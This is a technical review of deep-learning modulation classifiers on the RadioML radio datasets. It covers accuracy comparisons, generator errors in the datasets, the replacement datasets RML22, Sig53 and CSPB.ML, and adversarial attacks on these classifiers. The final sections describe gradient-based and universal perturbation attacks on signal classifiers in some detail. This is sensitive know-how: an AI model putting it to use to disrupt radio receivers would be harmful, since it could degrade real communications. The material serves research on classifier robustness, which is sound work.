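In 2022 *Deep Learning Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* listed transformers as a direction for future work. By July 2026 Huang and colleagues counted them among the networks that had significantly improved accuracy. Neither survey's own experiments include a transformer, so they don't show whether transformers beat MCLDNN on RadioML under the same conditions. Scores from separate papers are weaker evidence because the papers use different subsets and splits of the data.

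### Clean accuracy on RadioML

The next table gives clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on signals without adversarial perturbation. Only rows for the same dataset are comparable. For high SNR, Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux average over all windows at 0 dB and above, while the other sources report the accuracy at the single best SNR, which is always at least as high as that average. A dash means the source gives no figure.

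| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Accuracy at high SNR | Average over all SNRs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016.10A | VT-CNN2 | 2.83 million | 84% (0 dB and above) | – | Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux |
| 2016.10A | Residual network of 2017 | 0.18 million | 90% (0 dB and above) | – | Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux |
| 2016.10A | LSTM | 201,099 | 91.59% (12 dB) | – | Huang and colleagues |
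| 2016.10A | LSTM | 200,075 | – | 56.15% | *AI/ML-Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* |
| 2016.10A | CLDNN | 632,531 | – | 56.50% | *AI/ML-Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* |
| 2016.10A | MCLDNN | 405,887 | – | 59.82% | *AI/ML-Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* |
| 2016.10A | MCLDNN | 406,199 | 92.05% (10 dB) | – | *Deep Learning Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* |
| 2016.10A | MCLDNN | 406,199 | 92.95% (best SNR) | 62.08% | *An Efficient Deep Learning Model for Automatic Modulation Recognition* |
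| 2016.10A | PET-CGDNN | 71,871 | 91.36% (best SNR) | 60.44% | *An Efficient Deep Learning Model for Automatic Modulation Recognition* |
| 2016.10B | LSTM | 200,970 | 94% (18 dB) | – | *Deep Learning Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* |
| 2016.10B | MCLDNN | 0.11 million | 93.45% (18 dB) | – | Huang and colleagues |
| 2018.01A | Residual network of 2017 | 0.24 million | 88% (0 dB and above) | – | Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux |
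| 2018.01A | LSTM | 202,776 | 98.39% (22 dB) | – | *Deep Learning Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* |

The three rows for MCLDNN on 2016.10A show how much a result depends on who trains the network. Two versions of nearly the same size differ by 2.26 percentage points in average accuracy, more than the gap between MCLDNN and PET-CGDNN within one paper. A new network that beats a published score by one or two percentage points may just have been trained better. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by training each of their eight networks ten times from different random starting points. PET-CGDNN's results varied least from run to run.

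A network's size does not reliably predict its accuracy on these data. VT-CNN2 has about forty times as many parameters as PET-CGDNN but is less accurate. Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux attribute its lower scores to overfitting, in which a network fits details of its training examples that do not recur in new ones. Large residual networks designed for photographs, one with about 3.1 million parameters, also had disappointing accuracy in both the 2022 and 2026 comparisons.

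VT-CNN2 is an old and fairly weak target for an attack experiment. Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux found in 2020 that it scored six points lower than the 2017 residual network on 2016.10A.

### Why accuracy rises and then levels off

Accuracy plotted against SNR follows a stretched S-shaped curve. At −20 dB the noise has a hundred times the signal's power, and accuracy is close to the 9% that guessing among eleven schemes would give. Accuracy climbs steeply between about −10 and 0 dB and then levels off. O'Shea and colleagues called their 2016 network's performance at −10 dB "relatively abysmal", but at 0 dB the network identified almost every scheme well.

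Overall accuracy is the average of this curve over all SNRs. RadioML 2016.10A has the same number of windows at each of its 20 SNRs, ten of which are below 0 dB. MCLDNN's accuracy at the ten higher SNRs cannot exceed its peak of 92.95%, so with an overall average of 62.08%, it must have averaged at least 31% at the ten lower ones. A score near 60% therefore reflects good performance on clear signals and poor performance on very noisy ones. Adding more windows at −20 dB would lower the score even if the classifier stayed the same.

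The average accuracy partly reflects sensitivity. If a classifier reaches each accuracy at an SNR 2 dB lower, its average rises by one twentieth of the difference between its highest and lowest accuracy, or about 4 points. The 1.64-point gap between MCLDNN and PET-CGDNN therefore corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.8 dB.

In the 2017 experiments on 24 schemes, the SNR needed for a given accuracy varied by about 18 dB between schemes. Analog schemes were the easiest to recognise in noise, and dense constellations needed the strongest signals. The 2016 network needed 5 to 10 dB less signal than classifiers based on cumulants, though O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged that they had not compared it with the best feature-based systems.

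### The confusions that recur

The curve levels off below 100% because networks of every design confuse the same few pairs of schemes. At a peak accuracy of 92%, a network misclassifies 8% of windows. With eleven equally common schemes, that number of errors equals 88% of one scheme's windows, so two or three often-confused pairs can account for nearly all the errors.

One such pair is 16-QAM and 64-QAM. Both are square grids, and at the same average power, neighbouring points are 0.63 apart in 16-QAM and 0.31 apart in 64-QAM. At a total SNR of 4 dB and eight samples per symbol, even an ideal filter leaves noise with a standard deviation of about 0.16 along each axis, which is about half the 64-QAM spacing. The 64-QAM points therefore blur together, while the 16-QAM points are still fairly distinct. The window also holds only about 16 symbols, too few to cover all 64 points.

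All fourteen networks in the 2022 review confused some of these windows at 4 dB, and all eight of Huang and colleagues' networks did so at 0 dB. The review found slightly less confusion on 2016.10B, which it attributes to the larger number of training examples, so noise is probably not the only cause. The review names MCLDNN as the best network at separating the pair and gives its multi-channel structure as part of the reason. Huang and colleagues name the LSTM and give the same reason, although the LSTM has no multi-channel structure.

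The other persistent error is labelling wideband FM as AM-DSB. All fourteen networks made this error in 2022, as did almost all of Huang and colleagues' eight in 2026. Both transmitters send a bare carrier when the speaker in the source recording pauses. The reverse error is less common, probably because quiet speech changes an AM signal very little, so more AM-DSB windows than FM windows look like a bare carrier. A network that minimises its errors will then label all such windows AM-DSB.

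The 2018 release has more modulation schemes and more pairs that networks confuse. These include 16-PSK and 32-PSK, 64-APSK and 128-APSK, pairs of the larger QAM grids, and analog AM signals sent with and without a carrier.

### What these designs offer an attacker

An attacker can calculate how each input sample affects the output because every operation between the two has a usable derivative. These operations include multiplication, addition, gates, attention and softmax. The function that sets negative values to zero has a derivative everywhere except at zero, where the software picks a value. Training uses the chain rule to work backwards from the loss to each layer's weights. Continuing that calculation to the input gives the gradient of the loss for all 256 numbers in the window, and takes about as much computation as one training step on one example. Sadeghi and Larsson build their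 perturbations from this gradient.

The gradient can still be calculated when the samples are converted to amplitude and phase. The derivatives of phase with respect to I and Q are −Q/A² and I/A², which exist unless the amplitude A is zero. They grow in magnitude as A shrinks. A perturbation with half a sample's amplitude can turn its phase by up to 30 degrees, and one with a tenth of the sample's amplitude by up to about 6 degrees. Pulse shaping brings some signals close to zero between symbols, and a weak perturbation at those instants can greatly change the input to an LSTM of this type.

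By contrast, the feature-based classifier in the 2017 paper used decision trees, which compare each statistic with a threshold. A small change in the input usually doesn't change the result of any comparison, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker would need another method, such as trial and error or a differentiable substitute for the trees.

The fixed window also helps the attacker. VT-CNN2 accepts 128 samples at a time, so an attacker who knows the design can tell how long the perturbation has to be. It lasts about 128 microseconds at the sample rate that O'Shea and colleagues assumed in 2016, roughly one million per second. The network labels each window separately, so the attack has to succeed only within that time. However, the attacker may not know when a window begins. A receiver that combined the labels of many windows would be harder to mislead.

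A fixed input length is a design choice. Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux built two small networks that average their features over time before the dense layer. The larger has 97,663 parameters, accepts signals of any length without retraining, and reached 91% accuracy on 2016.10A at 0 dB and above. Its output is still differentiable, so accepting any length removes only one of the attacker's advantages. Most targets in the attack literature have a fixed input length. Sahay and colleagues, for example, built four: a fully connected network, a convolutional one, an LSTM with 75 units and a hybrid.

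None of these classifiers checks whether its input could have come from a real transmitter. Training penalises only wrong labels, and the network will process any list of 256 numbers. Softmax then divides a total probability of one among the known schemes, even if the window contains only noise or a scheme absent from the training data. A likelihood test has an explicit model of each signal, so a receiver using one can detect samples that are improbable under every model. The receiver could also demodulate the signal according to the proposed label and measure how far the symbols fall from the expected constellation points. The standard RadioML classifiers include neither check, so a perturbation only needs to change which scheme scores highest.

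## What is wrong with the RadioML datasets, and what do their replacements correct?

Some of RadioML's faults are errors, where the generating program does something other than what its documentation describes. Others are design choices that work as intended but limit what an accuracy figure can mean. Nearly all the documented errors concern the 2016 data. The creators of RML22, a corrected version that appeared in 2023, found them by checking the generator's code against the radio effects it should reproduce. Their findings change parts of the description given so far, which relied on O'Shea and West's own account of the program.

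### Tuning errors too small to matter

The generator is meant to mistune the receiver by up to 500 Hz, which would rotate the constellation by up to 115 degrees within one 128-sample window (0.64 milliseconds at the data's sample rate of 200 kHz). But the program starts each stream with no offset and lets it drift in random steps with a standard deviation of 0.01 Hz per sample. Because random steps partly cancel, the standard deviation of the offset after n samples is only 0.01√n Hz, which reaches 2.8 Hz at the end of the longest streams (80,000 samples, or 0.4 seconds). In 99.7% of cases the offset stays below 8.5 Hz. (The RML22 paper gives 6 Hz, but its formula yields 8.5.) The constellation therefore rarely rotates by more than 2 degrees within a window. By the paper's calculation, the drift would need about 278 million samples to reach 500 Hz.

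The simulated sampling clock drifts in the same way, and its errors are also negligible. The generator also has no block that gives each window a random starting phase, although a real receiver's oscillator has no fixed phase relation to the transmitter's. Papers that rely on the documentation repeat its claims. In July 2026, *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* still described 2016.10A as a simulation of realistic scenarios with frequency and timing offsets.

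This error seems to reduce accuracy very little. The RML22 tests all used one small convolutional network, with 117,739 parameters, so that only the data changed. After training on the 2016 data, the network correctly labelled 63% of noise-free, undistorted signals and 64% of signals with full-strength tuning and clock errors. In a separate experiment, the same network, trained only on undistorted signals, scored 100% on undistorted signals but 38% on signals with tuning and clock errors. The 2016 data must therefore contain enough rotation for a network to learn to ignore it. This rotation probably builds up over each stream. An offset of a few hertz barely turns the constellation within a window, but it typically adds up to about two thirds of a turn over a whole stream, so windows from different parts of the stream have different phases.

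The data are still a poor test of any method designed to track rotation within a window. The RML22 paper says that work on networks that estimate and correct clock effects should be re-examined, because there was hardly anything to correct. The finding also weakens one explanation for the success of recurrent networks on RadioML, that drift links samples across the whole window, since two degrees of rotation gives a network very little to exploit.

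The RML22 paper lists the order of the simulated stages as a further error. The RadioML program applies the frequency error before the reflections, whereas a receiver's frequency error arises after them. The paper concludes that this order doubles the error, but its equation doesn't support that, because it contains the original error only once, plus a shift of the same size in the channel's frequency response. A shift of a few hertz makes almost no difference to a channel sampled at 200 kHz. The program's order is also correct for the part of the error that arises in the transmitter.

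### The same stretch of fading, over and over

A program's random numbers follow a fixed sequence set by a starting value, the seed. The RadioML generator uses the same channel seed for every stream, so each stream passes through the same sequence of fading instead of a new sample from the Rician distribution. In *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification*, Boegner, Gulati and colleagues (2022) report the same fault in the 2016 data, where every modulation receives identically seeded impairments. They warn that a network may learn this shared channel and compensate for it internally instead of learning what distinguishes the signals.

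The RML22 paper goes further and calls the channel static. The generator sets the fading rate to 1 Hz, which corresponds to a receiver moving at 0.33 metres per second with a carrier of 900 MHz. The paper says the receiver moves 6 cm during a stream, but at that speed it would move 13 cm in the stream's 0.4 seconds. That is 0.4 of a wavelength, enough for the reflections to change noticeably. The channel is therefore static within a window but probably not across a stream.

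This fault also had little effect in their tests. The network trained on the 2016 data scored 60% on noise-free signals with fading and 63% on those without it. However, the test signals were simulated too, and the fading may have been mild at that sample rate.

### Noise levels that are not what the labels say

The noise error affects every window except those labelled 0 dB. GNU Radio's noise block takes the standard deviation of the noise as its input. For a signal with a power of one, the correct value is

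σ = 10^(−SNR/20).

The generator uses 10^(−SNR/10) instead, which doubles the SNR in decibels, so a window labelled 10 dB has an SNR of 20 dB. The labels in 2016.10A range from −20 to 18 dB, so the actual SNRs range from −40 to 36 dB.

Published curves of accuracy against SNR therefore have the wrong SNR scale. The steep rise they show between −10 and 0 dB actually occurs between −20 and 0 dB, and a network that seems 0.8 dB more sensitive than another is actually 1.6 dB more sensitive. Rankings of networks on the same data don't change, but comparing a RadioML score at a stated SNR with a score from another dataset, or with a receiver's specification, requires converting the label first.

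The noisiest windows contain so little information that no classifier can identify their modulation. At −40 dB, the signal energy in all 128 samples together is about a hundredth of the noise power in a single sample. Even a receiver that knew the exact waveform in advance and only had to decide whether it was present would be right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Boegner and colleagues criticise the wide SNR range as a design choice and do not mention the label error. They accept that very noisy windows help show where accuracy collapses, but researchers often leave these windows in the training set, where the network can learn nothing from them. In 2016.10A, 30% of the windows have labels of −10 dB or lower. Because the true SNR in decibels is double the label, these windows are actually at −20 dB or lower.

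### Silence where there should be speech

The analog signals are supposed to carry audio from a 53-minute podcast with about 140 million samples, but the generator restarts the recording for every stream and never gets beyond the first 10,000 samples. These cover less than a quarter of a second, before anyone speaks. RML22's creators plotted them and found only faint noise. They conclude that the error affects every analog window in the data.

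This error is a better explanation than pauses in speech for the familiar confusion of wideband FM with AM-DSB, because the input in these data is almost always silent. The confusion is therefore weak evidence of how well a network would separate the two in a real broadcast band.

The RML22 paper also reports an error in RadioML's GFSK signals. GFSK turns the carrier's phase forwards or backwards for each bit, and the modulation index sets how far, with an index of 1 meaning 180 degrees per symbol. The paper calculates an index of about 0.03 for RadioML, compared with 0.5 for Bluetooth, and calls the signal unrealistic.

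RML22's creators obtain an index of 0.03 by dividing the program's sensitivity setting, 0.1, by π. But by their own formula, this setting is a phase change in radians per sample, and RadioML has eight samples per symbol. The phase therefore changes by 0.8 radians, or 46 degrees, per symbol, which gives an index of about 0.25. By the same calculation, RML22's setting of 1.57 at two samples per symbol gives an index of 1.0, twice Bluetooth's. The two datasets clearly contain different GFSK signals, but RadioML's are probably less odd than RML22's creators think, and RML22 may overcorrect.

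### What the 23-point gain compares

For their main result, RML22's creators trained their network once on the 2016 data and once on RML22, then tested both versions on RML22 signals with eight samples per symbol. Averaged over all SNRs, the version trained on RML22 labelled 67% of the signals correctly, and the version trained on the 2016 data labelled 44% correctly. They repeated the test on four simpler sets, each with at most one kind of distortion.

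| Test signals | Trained on the 2016 data | Trained on RML22 |
|---|---|---|
| No distortion, no noise | 63% | 87% |
| Noise only | 38% | 56% |
| Tuning and clock errors only | 64% | 87% |
| Fading only | 60% | 86% |
| RML22, all effects | 44% | 67% |

The average gap over the five sets is also 23 points. But all five came from RML22's generator, so the network trained on RML22 had an advantage in every row. Some of the gap would appear with any two simulators whose settings differ, even if neither contained an error. The test shows that a network trained on the 2016 data handles RML22's signals badly, but not which network would do better on signals from an antenna.

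The gap comes mainly from three modulations. At SNRs above −5 dB, the network trained on the 2016 data recognised none of the GFSK signals, while the one trained on RML22 recognised all of them. The 2016-trained network also scored 65 points lower on both wideband FM and AM-DSB. Averaged over ten modulations, these three differences alone come to 23 points. On phase-shift keying and QAM, RML22's creators report a difference of only 6 points, which they attribute to the faulty clock effects. The 2016 data are therefore considerably better for these schemes than the overall gap suggests.

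### Text, symbol rate and the missing test set

Among the design choices, the use of English text looks like the most obvious flaw. RML22's creators tested its effect by generating three versions of their data, with digital signals that carried random bits, Shakespeare or Sherlock Holmes. Accuracy was 61% when random bits were used for both training and testing, and 73% when Shakespeare was used for both. A network trained on Shakespeare also scored 73% on Sherlock Holmes but only 58% on random bits, so it had learned something about English.

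In the standard code for text, every lowercase letter begins with the four bits 0110 or 0111. If a 16-QAM transmitter takes four bits per symbol, the first symbol of each lowercase letter can land on only two of the sixteen points. A network can recognise this pattern, but real transmitters remove it by scrambling or encrypting their data.

This experiment fed unscrambled text into RML22's generator, whereas O'Shea and West describe scrambling theirs. RML22's creators don't list the text among RadioML's errors. The 12 points therefore show how much a careless choice of source can inflate accuracy, but they don't measure the inflation on RadioML.

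The 2016 digital signals all have the same symbol rate, which probably does more harm. RML22's creators found that a network trained on signals with two samples per symbol did no better than guessing on signals with eight, and vice versa. When a receiver searches for unknown transmitters, their symbol rates are unknown too, so it would have to estimate the rate and resample the signal to match before using such a network.

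Boegner and colleagues also criticise the lack of a fixed test set. Each RadioML release is a single collection that every research group divides into training and test data in its own way, so two published scores may refer to different test signals. They would also replace the curve of accuracy against SNR with one overall figure, as is usual in image recognition, because single figures are easier to compare. But an overall figure depends on the mix of SNRs in the data, and an engineer choosing a receiver needs to know how it performs at a particular noise level.

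### Sixteen symbols and a 64-point grid

The RML22 paper confirms that the 2016 data has eight samples per symbol, and therefore 16 symbols per window. On average, 16 random symbols cover about 14 of the 64 points in 64-QAM and about 10 of the 16 points in 16-QAM.

The two schemes can still be told apart in principle despite the missing points. With no noise and a known phase, timing and strength, a 64-QAM window would fit a 16-QAM grid of the same spacing only if all 16 symbols fell in the central four-by-four block, which happens once in about 4.3 billion windows. Telling them apart becomes difficult when these quantities are unknown and the receiver has to rely on averages, which fluctuate widely over 16 symbols.

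16-QAM and 64-QAM differ in the average fourth power of their symbols' amplitudes, which is theoretically 1.32 for 16-QAM and 1.38 for 64-QAM when the symbols are scaled to unit average power. Over 16 noise-free symbols, the measured value has a standard deviation of about 0.13, twice the difference between the schemes. A classifier that picks the nearer theoretical value would be right about 59% of the time with 16 symbols and 75% with 128. It would need roughly 1,100 symbols, or about 9,000 samples at RadioML's symbol rate, to reach 98%. A neural network can combine many such clues, so these figures don't limit its accuracy, but they show why the two schemes are hard to tell apart even in strong signals.

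The noise-label error makes this explanation more important. A label of 4 dB means an actual SNR of 8 dB. At that SNR, even a receiver with an ideal filter would have noise with a standard deviation of about 0.10 on each axis, which is a third of the 64-QAM spacing rather than the half that the label implies. At the highest label the noise is almost negligible, so errors that persist there must come mainly from the short window, the remaining distortions and the networks themselves.

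Shortening the symbols fits more of them into a window but can lower accuracy. RML22 has two samples per symbol, so its 128 samples hold 64 symbols, compared with 16 in the version with eight samples per symbol. The network scored 61% on RML22 and 67% on the other version. At a given total SNR, a symbol with four times as many samples has four times the energy, a gain of 6 dB. Over the whole range of noise levels, that gain outweighed the loss of symbols. Only a longer window adds symbols without reducing the energy in each.

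Some researchers accept short windows to keep the delay low. *Learning Self-Awareness Models for Physical Layer Security in Cognitive and AI-enabled Radios* (2022), for example, classifies single symbols from the 2018 release. Its candidate modulations include 16-QAM, 32-QAM, 64-QAM and 256-QAM. A single symbol gives no information about how often a transmitter uses the other points of its constellation.

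### What is known about the 2018 release

There is less evidence against 2018.01A. Boegner and colleagues tested whether its signals are varied enough for modern networks. They used EfficientNets, a family of convolutional image networks in graded sizes, training them on a random 80% of the 2.5 million windows and validating on the rest. The smallest version, B0, overfitted immediately. They then randomly altered the training signals, a technique called augmentation, and trained B0 and the much larger B4 on the same schedule. The two reached similar accuracy at every SNR, and both eventually overfitted despite the augmentation.

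Boegner and colleagues conclude that the learning capacity of modern networks exceeds the complexity of the data, but noise could also explain their result. Almost a quarter of the windows have SNR labels of −10 dB or lower, and many of those may be impossible to classify. A network can lower its training loss on such windows only by memorising their noise, which wouldn't help even a larger network on new data. The experiment can't show whether the signals are too simple or too noisy, but repeating it without the noisiest windows could.

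It is also unclear where the signals in 2018.01A came from. DeepSig's old page calls the release "heavily validated" and lists over-the-air recordings, but the modulation and SNR labels don't identify them, so researchers can't test a classifier on the recordings alone. Whether the dataset is real or synthetic also causes confusion. *Learning Self-Awareness Models* introduces it as a "real dataset" and then describes how GNU Radio simulated its offsets, fading and noise. Until someone identifies the recordings, results on 2018.01A are best read as results on simulated signals.

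Some users have reported that the list of class names supplied with 2018.01A is in a different order from the labels in the file. This is unconfirmed, but anyone with the data can check by plotting a few strong signals, since on-off keying and 8PSK look very different. A wrong list would mislabel the confusion matrix and spoil any study that selects modulations by name, but it wouldn't change overall accuracy, because the network learns the same classes whatever they are called. DeepSig no longer supports the data, so users have to make such checks themselves.

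### RML22

RML22 keeps the general design of 2016.10A and corrects the generator. It omits AM-SSB and has 2,000 windows for each of ten modulations at each of 21 SNRs from −20 to 20 dB, for the total of 420,000 that *RadioLLM* reports. The generator draws a random starting offset for each window, so tuning errors span the intended range. A 128-sample window now lasts about 4.3 milliseconds, long enough for a 500 Hz offset to rotate the constellation more than twice. The generator also derives the tuning and clock errors from one simulated crystal, as in a real radio, adds a random phase, and picks speech from the whole podcast.

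The new fading follows a standard model from 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-phone standards, for a city with many reflections. The fading rate of 70 Hz corresponds to a moving vehicle. The latest reflection in the model arrives 5 microseconds after the first, while RML22 takes a sample every 33 microseconds, so the reflections hardly smear one symbol into the next and mostly change the strength and phase of the whole signal. The RML22 paper reports that accuracy fell when the signals were widened from the default 15 kHz to 100 kHz, and attributes the drop to stronger distortion by the reflections, most of which the default avoids.

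RML22 also leaves out three faults of real radio hardware, as its creators note: I/Q imbalance, a mismatch between the two measurement channels; oscillator leakage, which adds a constant tone; and amplifier distortion. Training on more kinds of distortion did not always improve accuracy either. Their network trained on the full RML22 set scored 61% on RML22 but only 52% on signals distorted only by noise, while a network trained only on such signals scored 62% on them.

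Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux introduced a smaller alternative, AugMod, in 2020. It contains 175,000 synthetic examples with random phases, delays, pulse shapes and sampling rates, so the symbol rate is no longer constant across signals. They built it to study these effects independently of RadioML, and made a second version that adds frequency offsets.

### Sig53 and TorchSig

Sig53, by Boegner and colleagues, departs further from RadioML. It has 53 classes in six families, including orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM). Wi-Fi and modern mobile networks use OFDM, which spreads data over many carriers at once. The dataset has about 6.5 million examples, divided into fixed training and validation sets for clean signals and another pair for impaired signals. Each example has 4,096 samples, or about 2,000 symbols at the set's typical two samples per symbol. That is enough for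 the fourth-power average to separate 16-QAM from 64-QAM when there is no noise.

Every impaired example has noise and a random pulse shape. The program adds six further impairments, each with its own probability:

| Impairment | Share of examples | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Phase shift | 90% | −180 to 180 degrees |
| Time shift | 90% | −32 to 32 samples |
| Frequency shift | 70% | −16% to 16% of the sample rate |
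| Rayleigh fading | 50% | 2 to 20 filter taps |
| I/Q imbalance | 90% | up to 3 dB in amplitude and 1 degree in phase |
| Resampling | 50% | factor of 0.75 to 1.5 |

The program draws these values anew across all classes, so a network can't rely on a common channel. The frequency shifts reach 16% of the sample rate, whereas the offset in the 2016 RadioML data rarely exceeds 0.005%.

The SNR runs from −2 to 30 dB, which removes most of the unlearnable examples. Boegner and colleagues state it as Es/N0, the energy per symbol relative to the noise. Some datasets fix the energy per bit instead, but Boegner and colleagues avoid this because a network could then infer the modulation from the noise level rather than the constellation. A 64-QAM symbol carries six bits and a BPSK symbol one, so at equal energy per bit the 64-QAM signal would be 7.8 dB stronger relative to the noise than the BPSK signal.

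Boegner and colleagues adapted XCiT, an image transformer, to radio signals, and it outperformed convolutional networks (EfficientNets) on Sig53. They found this notable because transformers had needed extra regularisation or a convolutional network as a teacher to do the same in image recognition, and XCiT needed neither. Conference slides from GNU Radio (2022) give accuracies of roughly 60–70% for both kinds of network. That range isn't comparable with the roughly 60% that networks average on RadioML 2016.10A, because Sig53 has nearly five times as many classes but far fewer signals that are too noisy to classify.

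Boegner and colleagues released the generator as part of TorchSig, an open-source toolkit that can also load the RadioML datasets. Anyone can inspect the code, change the impairments or generate new signals during training. Generating new signals addresses overfitting more directly than a larger fixed dataset would, because the network never sees the same example twice.

Sig53 is still entirely simulated. Its impairments don't include amplifier distortion or interference from a second transmitter on the same frequency, and its fading doesn't change within an example. It draws frequency shifts and resampling factors separately, although in a radio both errors may come from the same crystal. It has no analog speech signals, so it can't replace the speech portion of RadioML.

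### The CSPB.ML datasets

The CSPB.ML datasets come from the CSP Blog, Chad Spooner's blog about cyclostationary signal processing. *Enhancing Automatic Modulation Recognition for IoT Applications Using Transformers* describes the first, CSPB.ML.2018, as an attempt to fix the known errors in RadioML 2016.10B. Snoap (2023), in *Synthetic Digitally Modulated Signal Datasets for Automatic Modulation Classification*, lists the contents of that dataset and a companion, CSPB.ML.2022. Each dataset has 112,000 signals, 14,000 for each of eight digital modulations. The two use different generating parameters, so a researcher can train a network on one and test it on the other.

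The signals are much longer than RadioML's, at 32,768 samples each. A specialist can therefore measure a signal's symbol rate and other statistics and compare them with the labels. With a 128-sample window, such checks are often too imprecise to reveal an error. Snoap reports extensive tests of every signal in both sets.

The CSPB.ML sets also contained an error. The CSP Blog's *Tide is Turning* (2025) gathers posts about a fault in the random-number generator that gave some files identical signal parameters. If one such file is in the training data and another with the same parameters is in the test data, a network can score well by recognising parameters it has already seen. Spooner has since published corrected versions with R2 in their names. The fault resembles RadioML's repeated seed, but users are much more likely to find such a fault when each signal comes with its true parameters.

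CSPB.ML.2018 has thermal noise but no reflections or fading. *Enhancing Automatic Modulation Recognition* therefore adds a 3GPP model of 5G channels, with transmitters and receivers placed at random in a six-by-six-kilometre square. The resulting dataset, CSPB.ML.2018+, has 3,584,000 windows of 1,024 samples, 32 for each original signal. If a researcher splits these windows at random, pieces of one signal can end up in both the training and the test data, as with RadioML's overlapping windows.

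Most thermal noise arises in the receiver, after the signal has travelled through the channel. If a stored signal already contains noise, applying a simulated channel distorts that noise too. The CSP Blog now offers a noise-free version of the corrected 2018 set, so researchers can apply a channel first and add noise afterwards. Another set, CSPB.ML.2023, contains signals that share a frequency, a kind of interference missing from RadioML, RML22 and Sig53, but its signals are also synthetic.

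## What have attacks on classifiers trained on RadioML shown?

Sadeghi and Larsson showed in 2018 that perturbations no stronger than the background noise can make a network trained on RadioML mislabel every signal it receives. Later experiments showed similar weaknesses in other network designs and on the 2018 RadioML dataset. Results vary more on how well a perturbation computed on one network works on another, and there is little evidence about whether some designs resist attack better than others.

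### The standard experiment

In most of these experiments, researchers split a RadioML release at random into training and test windows and train a classifier. They then take test windows, often at a single high SNR, add a computed perturbation to the stored samples, and measure the classifier's accuracy. Repeating this at several perturbation strengths gives a curve of accuracy against PNR or PSR.

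Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024), in *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification*, spell out how to turn a PNR into a limit on the perturbation. If x is the stored window and ε is the greatest length (the square root of the energy) that the perturbation may have, then

ε = √(PNR · ‖x‖² / (SNR + 1)),

with PNR and SNR as plain ratios, not decibels. A stored window contains signal and noise together, so dividing its energy by SNR + 1 gives the energy of the noise. At an SNR of 10 dB, the noise has one eleventh of the energy. A PNR of −10 dB then allows a perturbation with 0.9% of the window's energy, which is a PSR of −20 dB. The SNR comes from the dataset's labels, so any error in the labels carries over into the published PNR.

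Accuracy under attack can only be interpreted alongside clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 windows labelled 10 dB from 2016.10A. Their undefended VT-CNN2 classified 74.5% of these windows correctly before any attack. With 1,000 windows, sampling error alone is about ±2.7 percentage points, so small differences between two such accuracy curves should be ignored.

### Gradient methods

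The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates the gradient of the loss L once and changes every number in the window by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here y is the correct label, and the sign function replaces each component of the gradient with +1 or −1. The limit ε applies to the change in each number, not to the length of the whole perturbation, so with 256 numbers the perturbation's energy is 256ε².

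A limit on each number suits images, where it roughly controls how visible the change is. A radio attacker's natural limit is total power. Many radio papers therefore drop the sign function and scale the gradient itself to the permitted length:

x_adv = x + ε · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂.

For a small perturbation of fixed power, following the gradient raises the loss the most. At equal power, the sign version raises it somewhat less, about 80% as much if the gradient's components follow a Gaussian distribution. Some papers call both versions FGSM, so a reader can't tell from the name which limit applied.

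Both versions assume that the gradient stays the same along the whole step, but it changes as the window moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

x_(t+1) = Π_ε(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y))).

The step size is α, and Π_ε is a projection that brings the result back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. With a power limit, the projection shrinks the total perturbation to length ε. Researchers often use ten steps of ε/4, which would total 2.5ε in a straight line, so the attack can reach the limit and then move along it towards a higher loss. The basic iterative method (BIM) is a closely related attack that also repeats the gradient step.

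Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Spectrum Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Automatic Modulation Classification*, compared the methods on a single network. They simulated signals in MATLAB, with eight modulations and RadioML's window length and SNR range. No attack could change any number by more than 0.1. PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM and also used less energy, because FGSM changes every number by the full amount allowed. The gap between the two at equal power would therefore be larger than the accuracy curves show.

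### Sadeghi and Larsson's attack on VT-CNN2

Sadeghi and Larsson trained VT-CNN2 on half of 2016.10A and kept the other half for testing. They reasoned that a single gradient step of fixed length may be longer than necessary or point towards a label that is hard to reach, so their algorithm searches for the shortest step that causes a misclassification.

For each modulation scheme, the algorithm calculates the direction of perturbation that shifts the network's output towards that scheme. It then tries a perturbation of half the maximum length in that direction. If the label changes, it tries a shorter one, and if not, a longer one. Ten halvings narrow the length to about a thousandth of the starting range. The algorithm keeps the shortest successful perturbation across all schemes.

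At all three SNRs tested, a perturbation about as strong as the noise caused 100% misclassification. Perturbations at most a tenth as strong as the noise still reduced accuracy considerably.

These conditions favour the attacker most, because the attacker knows the network, the signal and the timing exactly. The experiment shows how close the network's decision boundaries lie to ordinary signals, but not how much power a distant transmitter would need.

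### One perturbation for every window

Sadeghi and Larsson then removed the need to know the window by using a universal perturbation, a single fixed signal meant to cause errors on any input. Their method takes a small random set of windows (50 in their timing test) and calculates the gradient of the loss for each, scaled to length one. It stacks these gradients as the rows of a matrix, finds the matrix's first principal direction, along which the gradients have the most in common, and scales that direction to the permitted power to produce the perturbation.

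The calculation took 0.3 seconds on one graphics card. An earlier method from image recognition, which repeatedly computes a separate perturbation for each window, took 20.5 to 30.5 seconds and fooled the network less often. The published algorithm leaves the sign of the perturbation open. A principal direction can be given either sign, and reversing the perturbation can turn a rise in the loss for a particular window into a fall.

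At a PSR of −10 dB, the universal perturbation cut VT-CNN2's accuracy by half. Gaussian noise of the same power did much less damage, as one would expect from the network's clean accuracy curve. If the original SNR is 10 dB, adding noise at a tenth of the signal's power doubles the total noise and lowers the SNR to 7 dB, where the curve is still flat. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* reports that Flowers and colleagues also found FGSM more destructive than Gaussian noise.

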